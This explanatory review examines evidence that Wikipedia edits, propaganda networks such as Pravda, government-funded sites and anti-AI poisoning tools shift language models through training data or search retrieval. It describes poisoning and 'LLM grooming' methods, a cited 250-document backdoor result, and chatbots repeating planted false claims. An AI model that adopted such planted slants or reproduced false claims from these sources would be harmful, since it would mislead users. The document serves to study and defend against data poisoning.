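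The edited pages include those of McDonald's, the US senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank, according to *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study. One edit described a supermarket's promise to switch to cage-free eggs by 2027. The edits cite sources and follow Wikipedia's rules, but they deliberately give animal welfare more space. The group was also involved in the study. Gnauck is a member, and the volunteers supplied their own editing records. The researchers disclose that they work with animal-welfare organisations.

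### Tracing answers to the volunteers' sections

The researchers first used TrackStar, which scores a document by how similarly training on it and training on an answer would change the model's parameters. They took 36 animal-welfare sections and paired each with another section from the same page, such as a company's history. They ranked all 72 sections by their scores on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 170 questions. Eighty questions were about animal welfare, such as "What is Aldi's animal welfare policy?", and 90 were about other facts about the same companies and people, such as how many stores Aldi has.

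The volunteers' sections made up 68% of the five highest-scoring sections for the animal-welfare questions and 52% for the others, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But a section about hens is more relevant to a question about hens than a section about company history, whoever wrote it. Almost a third of the top sections for animal-welfare questions were about something else. TrackStar can score text that a model has never seen, so a high score doesn't show that Llama learned from the volunteers. The researchers did not check whether the edits were older than the model's training data.

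They next used MAGIC, which estimates how a model's loss on an answer would change without a particular training document. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B five times on 118 animal-welfare sections and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, with the documents in a different order each time. In every run, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions all came from the volunteers. A random ranking would produce that result in about one run in 1,250. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten came from the volunteers.

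To check MAGIC's estimates, the researchers left out five subsets of the documents in turn and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. The predictions ranked the subsets correctly in all ten runs. The study reports a p-value below 10⁻²³ for each run, which is far too small, because five items have a 1 in 120 chance of falling into the right order by luck. Ten correct rankings are still good evidence that MAGIC worked here.

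The comparison with random passages is the weak point, because almost any text about animal welfare, including a meat producer's press release, would probably have influenced the answers to these questions more than a random passage about a film or a river. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need animal-welfare text by other writers to separate the effect of the volunteers' framing from that of the subject.

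An even better comparison would use each page as it was before the volunteers edited it. The researchers deliberately avoided this because the old versions cover the same companies and some of the same topics, which would have made the difference between the two sets of documents smaller. But that smaller difference is what the volunteers changed. Wikipedia keeps every past version of a page, so researchers could train one copy of a model on the old pages and another on the new ones, then compare their answers.

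### Better prediction is not agreement

In the last test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the volunteers' sections and another on the random passages, and measured the perplexity of both kinds of text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

| Extra training text | Perplexity of animal-welfare text | Perplexity of random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 15.5 |
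| Volunteers' sections | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Random Wikipedia passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The headline figure of 32% compares a perplexity of 8.4 with 12.4 for the copy trained on random passages. That copy had become slightly worse than the original model at predicting animal-welfare text, so the improvement over the original is 29%. Training on random passages, which promote no cause, also lowered the perplexity of random passages by 26%. Most of the improvement is therefore what happens when a model trains on any kind of text.

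The study's abstract describes the animal-welfare text as "held-out", meaning the model had not trained on it. However, the methods section describes training on the 118 sections and then testing on both sets of text, and doesn't mention keeping any sections aside. If the researchers tested the model on its own training text, some of the improvement is memorisation.

Even a fair test of perplexity would not measure opinion, because a model can predict a text well without expressing the same views in its answers. Brazilek and colleagues accept that they measured how well models predicted text, not what a chatbot tells its users.

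### Would 125 edits matter in a commercial model?

Commercial models learn from far more text than the small model did in these tests. Brazilek and colleagues argue that this weakens the effect of the edits only two- to fivefold. They assume that a large model trains on 15 trillion tokens and the small one on 1 trillion, and that developers give Wikipedia three times its normal weight and pass over it three times:

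15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

This formula uses the wrong starting point, because the measured effects came from fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of them by the volunteers, rather than from the small model's pretraining. If those documents averaged 500 tokens, they contained 118,000 tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 127 million times as large, or 14 million times after allowing for the extra weight on Wikipedia.

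The edits' share of the text on their topic matters more than their share of the whole corpus, so their effect would not shrink by a factor of 14 million. Few documents may discuss Aldi's animal-welfare policy, and a Wikipedia section could be a large part of that text. But Brazilek and colleagues also argue that news reports, trade magazines and campaign groups reinforce the facts in the edits by repeating them. If so, a model could have learned the same facts without the volunteers. The edits probably matter most for details that only Wikipedia reports prominently.

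### Which sentences shift a model's answers

A companion study comes closer to measuring opinion. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, 100 pairs for each of ten features of writing. Only one passage in each pair had the feature. In a pair testing moral vocabulary, for example, one passage called freeing a trapped animal a "moral duty" and the other called it a "protocol". For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of each of two base models on the 100 passages with the feature and another copy on the 100 without it, and repeated this five times.

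They then gave each copy 50 questions with two possible answers. Both answers mentioned the animals' welfare in nearly the same words, but only one came down on the animals' side. The model's preference is

preference = average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer − the same average for the other answer

A positive number means the model favours the pro-animal answer. The table shows how much higher the preference was after training on passages with each feature than after training on those without it. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

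| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192* | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174* | +0.073* |
| Emotion words | +0.171* | +0.043 |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164* | +0.039 |
| Storytelling | +0.162* | +0.029* |
| Severe harm | +0.103* | +0.110* |
| Events happening now | +0.069* | +0.069* |
| First person | +0.003 | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064* | −0.072* |
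| Hedging | −0.142* | −0.095* |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model picks up a position from text that asserts one, but learns little about it from text that only describes a scene. But both original models already chose the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions, so there was little new opinion to teach. Llama's preference fell from 0.774 to 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words, and to 0.485 after training on passages without them. The positive effect of emotion words in the table therefore means that passages with them weakened the original preference less than passages without them. Only moral vocabulary, evaluative claims and severe harm raised Llama's preference above its starting point.

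Some of the effects may come from style. The researchers note that the pro-animal answers use slightly more plain statements, while the other answers make more concessions. A model trained on confident sentences might prefer the more confident answer whatever it says about animals. Certainty and hedging are almost opposites, yet only hedging had a clear effect on Mistral.

The companion study also casts doubt on the first study's perplexity test. Brazilek and Dunn had tried perplexity and found strong effects for two features. When they rewrote the passages so that both versions used the same animal-welfare words, the effects nearly disappeared, because the model had been learning the vocabulary and not the position. They also abandoned MAGIC, whose estimates shrank as they added data and sometimes changed sign. They think MAGIC had worked on the Wikipedia edits because the random passages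 were about completely different subjects.

Wikipedia's rules require neutral language, so other editors would probably remove moral vocabulary and evaluative claims, two of the features that shifted Llama most. The edits that MAGIC ranked highest contained specific dates, organisations and promises. Volunteers can probably teach a model that a company broke a promise about its hens more easily than they can teach it that keeping hens in cages is wrong.

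### Coordinated political editing of Wikipedia

Other groups have edited Wikipedia for openly political ends, and some have broken its rules. *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine accounts targeted candidates in five swing districts during the 2026 US midterm campaign. Sockpuppets are accounts that one person or group runs while posing as several people. In September, one account rewrote the section on the political positions of Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate in Arizona, and deleted text that called him a moderate.

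The longest-running disputes concern Israel and the Palestinians. In one case, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors that settles serious disputes, banned eight editors from the topic. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* reports that the eight came from both sides and that the committee punished their conduct, such as repeatedly undoing each other's changes, without judging the content. Editors now need at least 500 contributions over at least 30 days to edit pages on the topic. In April 2025, the committee banned two more editors from the whole site after reviewing a 244-page dossier on activity on a pro-Palestinian group's chat server, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025).

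Wikipedia also bans recruiting outsiders to influence its internal decisions. Hassan's *A Wikipedia founder is barred from editing articles on the site* reports that in June 2026 editors barred Larry Sanger, a founder who has long accused the site of left-wing bias, after he publicised a proposal for more diverse viewpoints to his 93,000 followers on X. A reader of the summary of Brazilek and colleagues' study raised the same rule about the animal-welfare volunteers. Another replied that the rule doesn't prevent people from inviting new editors to work on a subject.

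Banning a Wikipedia editor doesn't undo their edits, and the surviving text can enter every later corpus that includes Wikipedia. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, makes this point in *Damage Done* (2026). It had earlier accused about 30 editors of a coordinated campaign against Israel. Stub (2026), in *Biased Wikipedia edits on Israel, Oct. 7 remain on site*, reports that the ADL found 346 of 382 edits by one banned account still in place across six articles. The ADL has a stake in the dispute, and the count doesn't show how many of those edits were biased. The ADL also says the pages feed into AI training, which is likely because most large corpora include Wikipedia, but it offers no evidence that they changed a model's answers.

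How long an edit stays up largely determines whether a model can learn from it. If a developer copies Wikipedia on one random day of the year, an edit that lasted ten days has about a 3% chance (10/365) of being in the copy, while an edit that nobody reverses is certain to be there. Open manipulation during an election, which attracts reporters and administrators, may therefore leave less in the training data than years of small changes that follow the rules.

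A small language may be the best place to look for an effect. Brazilek and colleagues cite research on how a small group took control of Wikipedia editions in the Serbo-Croatian languages. Researchers could ask a model the same political questions in Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian, which are very similar, and check whether its answers differ in the direction of the slant on the pages the group controlled. Wikipedia's edit histories would show what the group added and when. Differences between the languages could still come from their news media, so researchers would also need to train a model with and without the pages.

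### Communities that want to damage the models

Some online groups oppose AI and try to spoil its training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose generative AI, four support it, two host debates between supporters and opponents, and four discuss AI in general. The researchers searched the posts for 46 known tools and practices, then used a language model to classify the 23,913 matches. It labelled 3,312 of them as describing an action against AI.

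Many of these "actions" are only posts that discuss a tool or ask how to use it. Only 151 of the actions, or 4.6%, involved data poisoning. Far more involved detecting AI-written text or altering pictures so that image generators can't learn from them. The search found nearly every post about a named tool but missed most actions that didn't involve one, such as opting out of training, so data poisoning may be an even smaller share of what these communities do.

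The best-known poisoning tool is Poison Fountain, a web service that gives crawlers newly generated text and code with deliberate errors. Three people checked 322 samples and found errors in 68% of them. One sample was a baseball report about a nonexistent team, the Fort Worth Astros. A single developer runs the service and wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit community. Other tools are crawler traps, which lead a crawler through endless generated pages to keep it busy.

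These tools aim to make models worse, not to move them to the left or right. Futurism described Poison Fountain in January 2026 as an attempt to sabotage AI models. A model that learned from the baseball report would know less about baseball, but its politics would stay the same. Any success would therefore show up in tests of accuracy or programming, not in measures of political slant.

Zhang and colleagues found that text from the tools has reached web archives. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 different documents from three addresses that Reddit users had identified. Of these, 495 came from a crawler trap called Nepenthes and 14 from Poison Fountain. If the six archives from those months were each about as large as the October one, these documents make up roughly one page in 23 million. The tools' own developers ran all three addresses, so the count is little guide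 to how many other websites use the tools. The researchers found another 4,353 documents on two sites belonging to the developer of a different trap, which no Reddit post in their data had mentioned.

The researchers also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a widely used open training corpus. They searched two of its source archives, which together supplied more than 443 million of its documents. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second, so it almost certainly came from there.

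Fourteen Poison Fountain documents are far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, and even this comparison makes the tool look more effective than it is. All 250 documents trained the model to give the same response to the same phrase, while Poison Fountain writes a new document with different errors for each request, so its documents don't reinforce one another.

Curation would remove little of the flawed code. In a test with the data pipeline for StarCoder2, a programming model, 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. The pass rate for the tool's text ranged from 0.1% to 51% across three web pipelines. The 93.6% figure applies only if the code has already reached a public repository, which is where StarCoder2's developers got their files. Zhang and colleagues show that the material is present, but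 they did not train a model on it to test its effect.

Opposition to AI could still tilt models indirectly by removing text from their training data. Zhang and colleagues note that by July 2025 more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers, and among American news sites, centre-left outlets block them more often than conservative ones.

### Staged posts and votes on Reddit

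Reddit also attracts people who want to influence readers or AI tools without damaging the models. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies in a debate forum, r/changemyview, to test whether the replies could change people's minds. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) described the experiment after the forum's moderators learned of it. A crawler could not have distinguished these replies from sincere ones.

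Marketers have a commercial reason to do something similar. 404 Media reports that Reddit moderators have seen more bot accounts and more staged conversations in which both the post and its comments are a hidden advertisement. Its article *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes experiments in which even a single short comment could change what AI search tools recommend. The experiments tested text that the tools retrieved while answering, so they don't measure what a model learns in pretraining.

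Evidence of organised voting is thinner. Zhang and colleagues found 12 posts about harassment or pressure in the pro-AI communities, and only five proposed a concrete step, such as reporting opponents to Reddit or voting together. Votes affect which posts people see, but they would affect training only if developers used vote scores to choose posts.

In June 2026, OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) recorded that DuckDuckGo's AI feature had reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, a story that members of a Reddit group had spread on purpose. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) put the group's following at 46,000, although it had existed only since January. The AI feature cited fabricated news stories, so it most likely found the claim through search while answering rather than learning it in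 training, even though the case was labelled "data poisoning".

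## Have propaganda networks changed the models, or only their search results?

The false report of Trump's death probably reached DuckDuckGo's users through search. Several research groups fear that Russian propaganda has also changed the models themselves. They are mostly concerned about the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages.

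### Millions of articles, few human readers

Spider's Web's *Mój chatbot Władimir. Jak Rosjanie zatruwają wielkie modele językowe* (2026) reports that Viginum, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, linked the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that the network's roughly 150 sites publish no original content, but copy Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and similar sources.

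The German broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 articles on the German version over three years and found that 80% of the sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Output there seems to be falling, since it averaged about 730 articles a day over the three years but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

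The idea that the network writes for chatbots comes from a February 2025 report by the American Sunlight Project, a US group that works against disinformation. In its 2026 follow-up, *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group recalls finding the sites so awkward for people to use that it concluded they were mainly for automated programs. It called the practice LLM grooming. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, adds that the English-language site gives crawlers a full list of its pages. Many ordinary publishers do the same to attract search traffic, so this is weak evidence of intent.

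John Mark Dougan, a Kremlin propagandist, told a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", Sadeghi reports. To find out whether anyone has succeeded, most researchers have questioned chatbots.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, where Sadeghi works, tracks false claims online. In March 2025 it asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. Seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*.

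A month later, Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

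The researchers used 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned false claims that well-known media had already debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories from Pravda sites, with names or places that no fact-checker had covered. The table shows which questions led to Pravda citations.

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 (9%) |
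| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Obscure claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The audit found Pravda citations in 8% of answers overall, but that figure depends on the mix of questions. Pravda was cited in 13% of answers about obscure claims and in none about widely debunked ones. None of these figures measures how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, since few people ask about a false story they haven't already heard.

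The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap between 5% and 33%, though. Even if all 21 false answers had been replies to NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would have been only 13%. Alyukov and colleagues argue that NewsGuard also worded its questions to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and that it counted answers that mentioned a false claim but flagged it as disinformation. They point out that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its rules for classifying answers, so outsiders can't check either point. The choice of chatbots probably matters too, since Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, compared with 3.8% for Copilot and Grok in Switzerland.

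Before this criticism appeared, Sadeghi wrote that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. She acknowledged that chatbots do well on events that many outlets have covered. For example, all but China's DeepSeek correctly described the massacre of civilians in Bucha as a Russian atrocity. She thought the danger lay in obscure subjects, so those were the right ones to test.

She also reports that when NewsGuard reran its test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same stories from other Russian sources. Counting Pravda links would miss those answers. NewsGuard sells developers a service that detects such claims, so it has a commercial interest in showing the problem is serious.

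### Are data voids an alternative explanation?

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, not because anyone had groomed them. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of question. But a flood of articles should have the largest effect on topics nobody else is writing about, because the network's share of the coverage is highest there. Successful grooming would therefore produce much the same pattern as an accidental data void.

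Propagandists can also create a data void and fill it. In January 2025 Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen, who had supposedly died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. No reliable page about him existed, and several chatbots repeated the story. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some data voids may be artificial. Their audit shows where false answers occur, but not whether someone planned them.

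GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports an audit of two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. GDI, the Global Disinformation Index, is a non-profit that rates the risk of disinformation on news sites. It tested only data voids, asking the models about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites and had little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude presented it as true in 28% of those cases and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. On such questions, a recent model can still do as badly as the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit.

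The answers also varied when a question was repeated. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral sometimes answered that it had found no evidence for the claim and sometimes stated it as fact. Asking each question only once could easily lead auditors to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Two other audits were broader. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Almost one-fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state. Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human-rights group founded by the late Wagner chief Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, 16.6% of the answers used the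 group's material in a way that could serve propaganda, and 52% rejected or refuted the claims.

### Russian-language answers about Latvia's election

In September 2026 Jānis Sārts, the director of NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, said that someone had most likely poisoned language models deliberately ahead of Latvia's parliamentary election. bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026) reports that the centre asked several models more than 50 questions and found signs of Russian propaganda in about 40% of the Russian-language answers. A similar test in another country found nothing comparable, which suggested that Latvia was a target.

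The centre's full study, published in November, reached a different conclusion. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers about the election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. The share of answers that cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state was 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

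They attribute this mainly to retrieval, not to a coordinated campaign, partly because the rate did not rise before the election. It probably would have risen if someone had been publishing material to influence the vote.

Only 44 of the assistants' 4,531 hostile citations, or 1%, led to the Pravda network, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The assistants cited the Russian Foreign Ministry, the state news agency Sputnik, the online encyclopedia Ruwiki and long-established Russian-language sites far more often.

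Around Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, compared with at most 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic and Somali. A campaign against Latvia's election would not explain the Swedish figure, but a search that finds mostly Russian sites when the question is in Russian would explain both the Swedish and Latvian results.

The timing argument is limited, because propaganda that had been online for years would also be expected to produce a flat rate. The researchers link Latvia's higher rate to Russia's long effort to influence Russian speakers abroad. They also contrast retrieval with coordinated interference, not with training. Citations record what an assistant looked up, so counting them could hardly reveal an effect of pretraining.

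The differences between assistants support the retrieval explanation. For Russian questions about Latvia, Gemini cited hostile-state sources in 57.5% of answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI Search in 16.8%. Gemini and AI Overviews are both Google products, yet their rates differ almost threefold, which suggests that how a product selects sources has a large effect on the rate.

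Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids explain these citations less well than those in the smaller audits. Wording also mattered. When the researchers asked in Russian about discrimination against Russian speakers in Latvia, 80% of answers cited a hostile-state source, compared with 56.7% when they asked neutrally about minority-language rights.

Citing a Russian state source can be reasonable, as when an assistant cites the Foreign Ministry for the Russian government's position. The assistants' answers were generally factual, but of the 773 that drew on selected Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the main text.

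The table compares the audits. The 33% is the share of answers that repeated a false story, while the 34.6% is the share that cited a certain kind of source, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, reported by Sadeghi | 15 false Pravda stories | 10 | Repeated the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions on false Kremlin claims | 4 | Supported the claim | 5% |
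| ISD | The war in Ukraine | 4 | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
| Demos, reported by Jauns.lv | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 5 | Used the group's material in a way that could serve propaganda | 16.6% |
| GDI | Claims in data voids | 2 | Presented the claim as true | 20% and 34% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election, in Russian | 4 | Cited a hostile-state source | 34.6% |

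### Do Europeans receive half a million such answers a month?

None of these percentages shows how many people see such answers. The American Sunlight Project estimated this for the European Union by multiplying several figures for each country:

answers per month = population × share who use chatbots for news × Ukraine's share of searches × questions per visit × 0.18

The estimate combined the shares of news users from a Reuters survey, Ukraine's popularity as a topic from Google Trends, the number of questions per visit from a study of chatbot use, and ISD's 18% rate of Russian citations. It came to 504,060 answers a month, 126,710 of them in Germany.

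Dividing the German figure by 0.18 gives about 704,000 chatbot answers about Ukraine a month. The group's figures imply that about 4% of Germans, or roughly 3.4 million people, use chatbots for news. The estimate therefore depends on about one question about Ukraine a month for every five of these users.

The group calls this a conservative baseline, partly because it counts only one visit a month for each news user. That assumption makes the total too low, but other steps could make it too high or too low. For example, Google Trends scores topics relative to one another. In the group's illustration, Trump scores 50 and the World Cup 100, so Trump accounts for a third of searches. Adding a third topic with a score of 50 would reduce his share to a quarter, even if people searched for him just as often. Ukraine's share similarly depends on which other topics the group compared it with.

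The 18% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. ISD deliberately biased some of its questions in Russia's favour, and the chatbots cited Russian sources more often in reply to those. If most users ask neutral questions, the real rate is lower. Citing a Russian source is also different from repeating its claims. Alyukov and colleagues found that 5% of answers supported a false claim. Using that rate would cut the total to about 140,000, and it may also be too high, because it came from questions about known falsehoods.

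The estimate also provides little evidence about grooming. If the pattern in the Latvian study holds across the EU, nearly all of these answers would cite openly Russian state media and institutions, which existed long before chatbots. Only about one in 100 citations would be to the Pravda network.

### Governments that pay for pages aimed at chatbots

Israel, like Russia, is suspected of publishing material aimed at chatbots. Two campaigns on its behalf are unusually well documented because American law requires people who work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file the material they distribute.

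The larger one belongs to Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. The firm's contract with the Israeli government is worth $46.5 million, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). In its first agreement, the firm promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the team built nine websites, then tested them on an imitation AI platform to see whether the platform would use their content. The team told Axios it was "seeing success" in getting popular AI systems to use information from the sites, but declined to provide data. Most of the sites have only a few hundred visitors a month.

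The other campaign is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like a think tank. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) found that it had published more than 100 unsigned reports since 6 August 2026. A small notice at the bottom of its website discloses that an advertising firm, Piro, created it on behalf of the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro has received $900,000 from Israel. The agreement Piro filed with the Justice Department doesn't mention an aim of influencing AI, and Piro's co-founder told Politico that the work puts accurate, sourced facts on the public record. But Piro advertises "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility" on its website.

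The Justice Department has the reports on file. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026), which the department received on 11 August, begins by stressing that no court has entered a verdict on war crimes in Gaza. A statement like this can be accurate and still shape an answer by what it puts first, so an audit that counts false claims would miss it. For *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), the institute also put the same 20 questions to ChatGPT and Reddit's search. ChatGPT refuted the conspiracy theory every time, while the Reddit results affirmed it about seven times as often as they refuted it.

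Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the institute's articles when asked about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, according to Calcalist. Those citations almost certainly came from retrieval, because the articles were only days or weeks old.

The articles could still end up in later training data, possibly without the disclosure, because text extraction may remove a notice at the bottom of a page along with the menus.

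Russian agencies apparently have similar plans. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises leaked documents that Bloomberg obtained from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The plans include imitations of Wikipedia and reference sites designed for crawlers to collect as training data. One operation aimed at Germany involved more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The documents are good evidence of what the agency wanted, but they don't show that any model learned from this material.

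### How to tell training from retrieval

Asking the same questions with search switched off shows how a model answers without looking anything up. But it may then agree with a false claim only because the question suggests it or because it is guessing, so researchers also need an older model whose training data end before the campaign began. If *r* is the share of answers that repeat the network's claims,

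effect of retrieval = *r*(new model, search on) − *r*(new model, search off)

effect of training = *r*(new model, search off) − *r*(old model, search off)

Suppose the new model repeats the claims in 30% of answers with search and 12% without, and the old model repeats them in 10% without. Retrieval would then account for 18 percentage points and training for at most about 2. The two models differ in more than their data, so the comparison isn't perfect. Researchers could improve it by also testing false claims that they invented and nobody has published. If the new model had become more willing to agree with any false claim, it would repeat those more often too.

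The audits described above tested chatbots largely through answers that drew on the web, so their percentages either mix the effects of training and search or measure only search. GDI partly separated the two by blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. The sites had appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers, and with the block they appeared in one. Claude agreed with the false claim about as often as before, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. It may have found the claims on other sites or followed the wording of the question, but 34 answers are too few to tell which.

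According to Responsible Statecraft, an investigation by the news site Drop Site found that chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, "had been successfully trained on data from" Parscale's websites. But a chatbot that cites these sites may have found them through search, and finding them in a training dataset would show only that they were included, not that they affected the model.

### What researchers have found in trained models

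DFRLab came closest to testing a model with search turned off. It gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which can't look anything up, the opening sentences of known propaganda articles to see whether it would continue them word for word. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most of the Pravda network's articles appeared, so the test could not show whether a model had learned from them.

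DFRLab tested the model on older material. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced a Chinese state television channel's press release promoting a documentary about the Iraq War.

Results for other campaigns were mixed. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, but the model could not continue any of the articles DFRLab tried. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, load their text only when a browser runs the page's code, so the copies DFRLab checked in Common Crawl contained no article. But paid press releases on the network's sites, such as the Iraq War release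 DFRLab cites, load without such code. The model also recited phone numbers and addresses from announcements by firms linked to the network.

These tests show that some propaganda reached the model's training data, but not which site it came from or whether it changed the model's views. The same limits apply to the Chinese state phrases that commercial models could complete. Failure to recite an article is weak evidence that the model never trained on it, because models can recite only a small part of their training text. The RT article and the Chinese press release look like ordinary publicity for human readers, so they are better examples of contamination than of grooming.

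DFRLab argues that Pravda's articles will "almost certainly" skew future models. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. If those 40,000 survived curation at the same rate as the pages Ettinger and colleagues processed for Olmo 3, about 1,500 would remain. They would be a negligible share of the text about the war in Ukraine, but they could be most of the text about an invented pilot.

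DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but that result concerns backdoors, and training data contains almost no text that competes with a backdoor. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media, in which the added text was all state news, is stronger evidence that state propaganda in pretraining can shift a model's answers.

Researchers could now test Pravda's effect directly by comparing Olmo 3 with a newer model trained the same way on web archives that run to the end of 2025. Olmo 3's archives end in December 2024, when Common Crawl held almost nothing from the English-language Pravda site. With search off, researchers would ask both models about stories that Pravda sites published before the end of 2025. If the newer model repeated the stories more often, they could retrain it without the network's pages to confirm the cause.

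## Would filtering or rebalancing the data remove the slant?

A developer who distrusts a source such as the Pravda network can leave its pages out of the next training corpus. When the aim is to keep out planted text, the problem is mainly one of detection. If the developer instead wants to change the political mix of text that people wrote sincerely, they also have to decide what the right mix would be.

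### Keeping planted text out

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the curation pipeline. They did not test any of these changes or estimate how much useful text each would remove.

The simplest defence against planted comments is to treat readers' comments separately from the page above them, either by deleting them or by filtering them more strictly. A planted comment could then no longer pass the filters because it appeared under a good article. But forum posts are also user-submitted text. Comment sections and forums supply about 8% of cleaned web text, and applying the rule to both would remove most of the corpus's ordinary public argument. Exempting forums would let a campaign post there instead.

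To defend against planted text, developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would reduce the effect of automated commenting, but not of a campaign that registers accounts, edits Wikipedia or runs its own websites. It would also give less weight to the articles on those pages, and the change might not be politically neutral. Blogs supply a larger share of the right-leaning documents in Dolma than of the left-leaning ones, so if blogs accept anonymous comments more often than newspapers do, the lower weight would move the corpus to the left.

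Finally, a developer could compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag pages that have gained comments. This would flag a sudden wave of comments on old articles, but also every lively discussion. The check can't work on a page that the crawler has visited only once, and in Olmo 3's pipeline it would have to run before deduplication removes the older copies.

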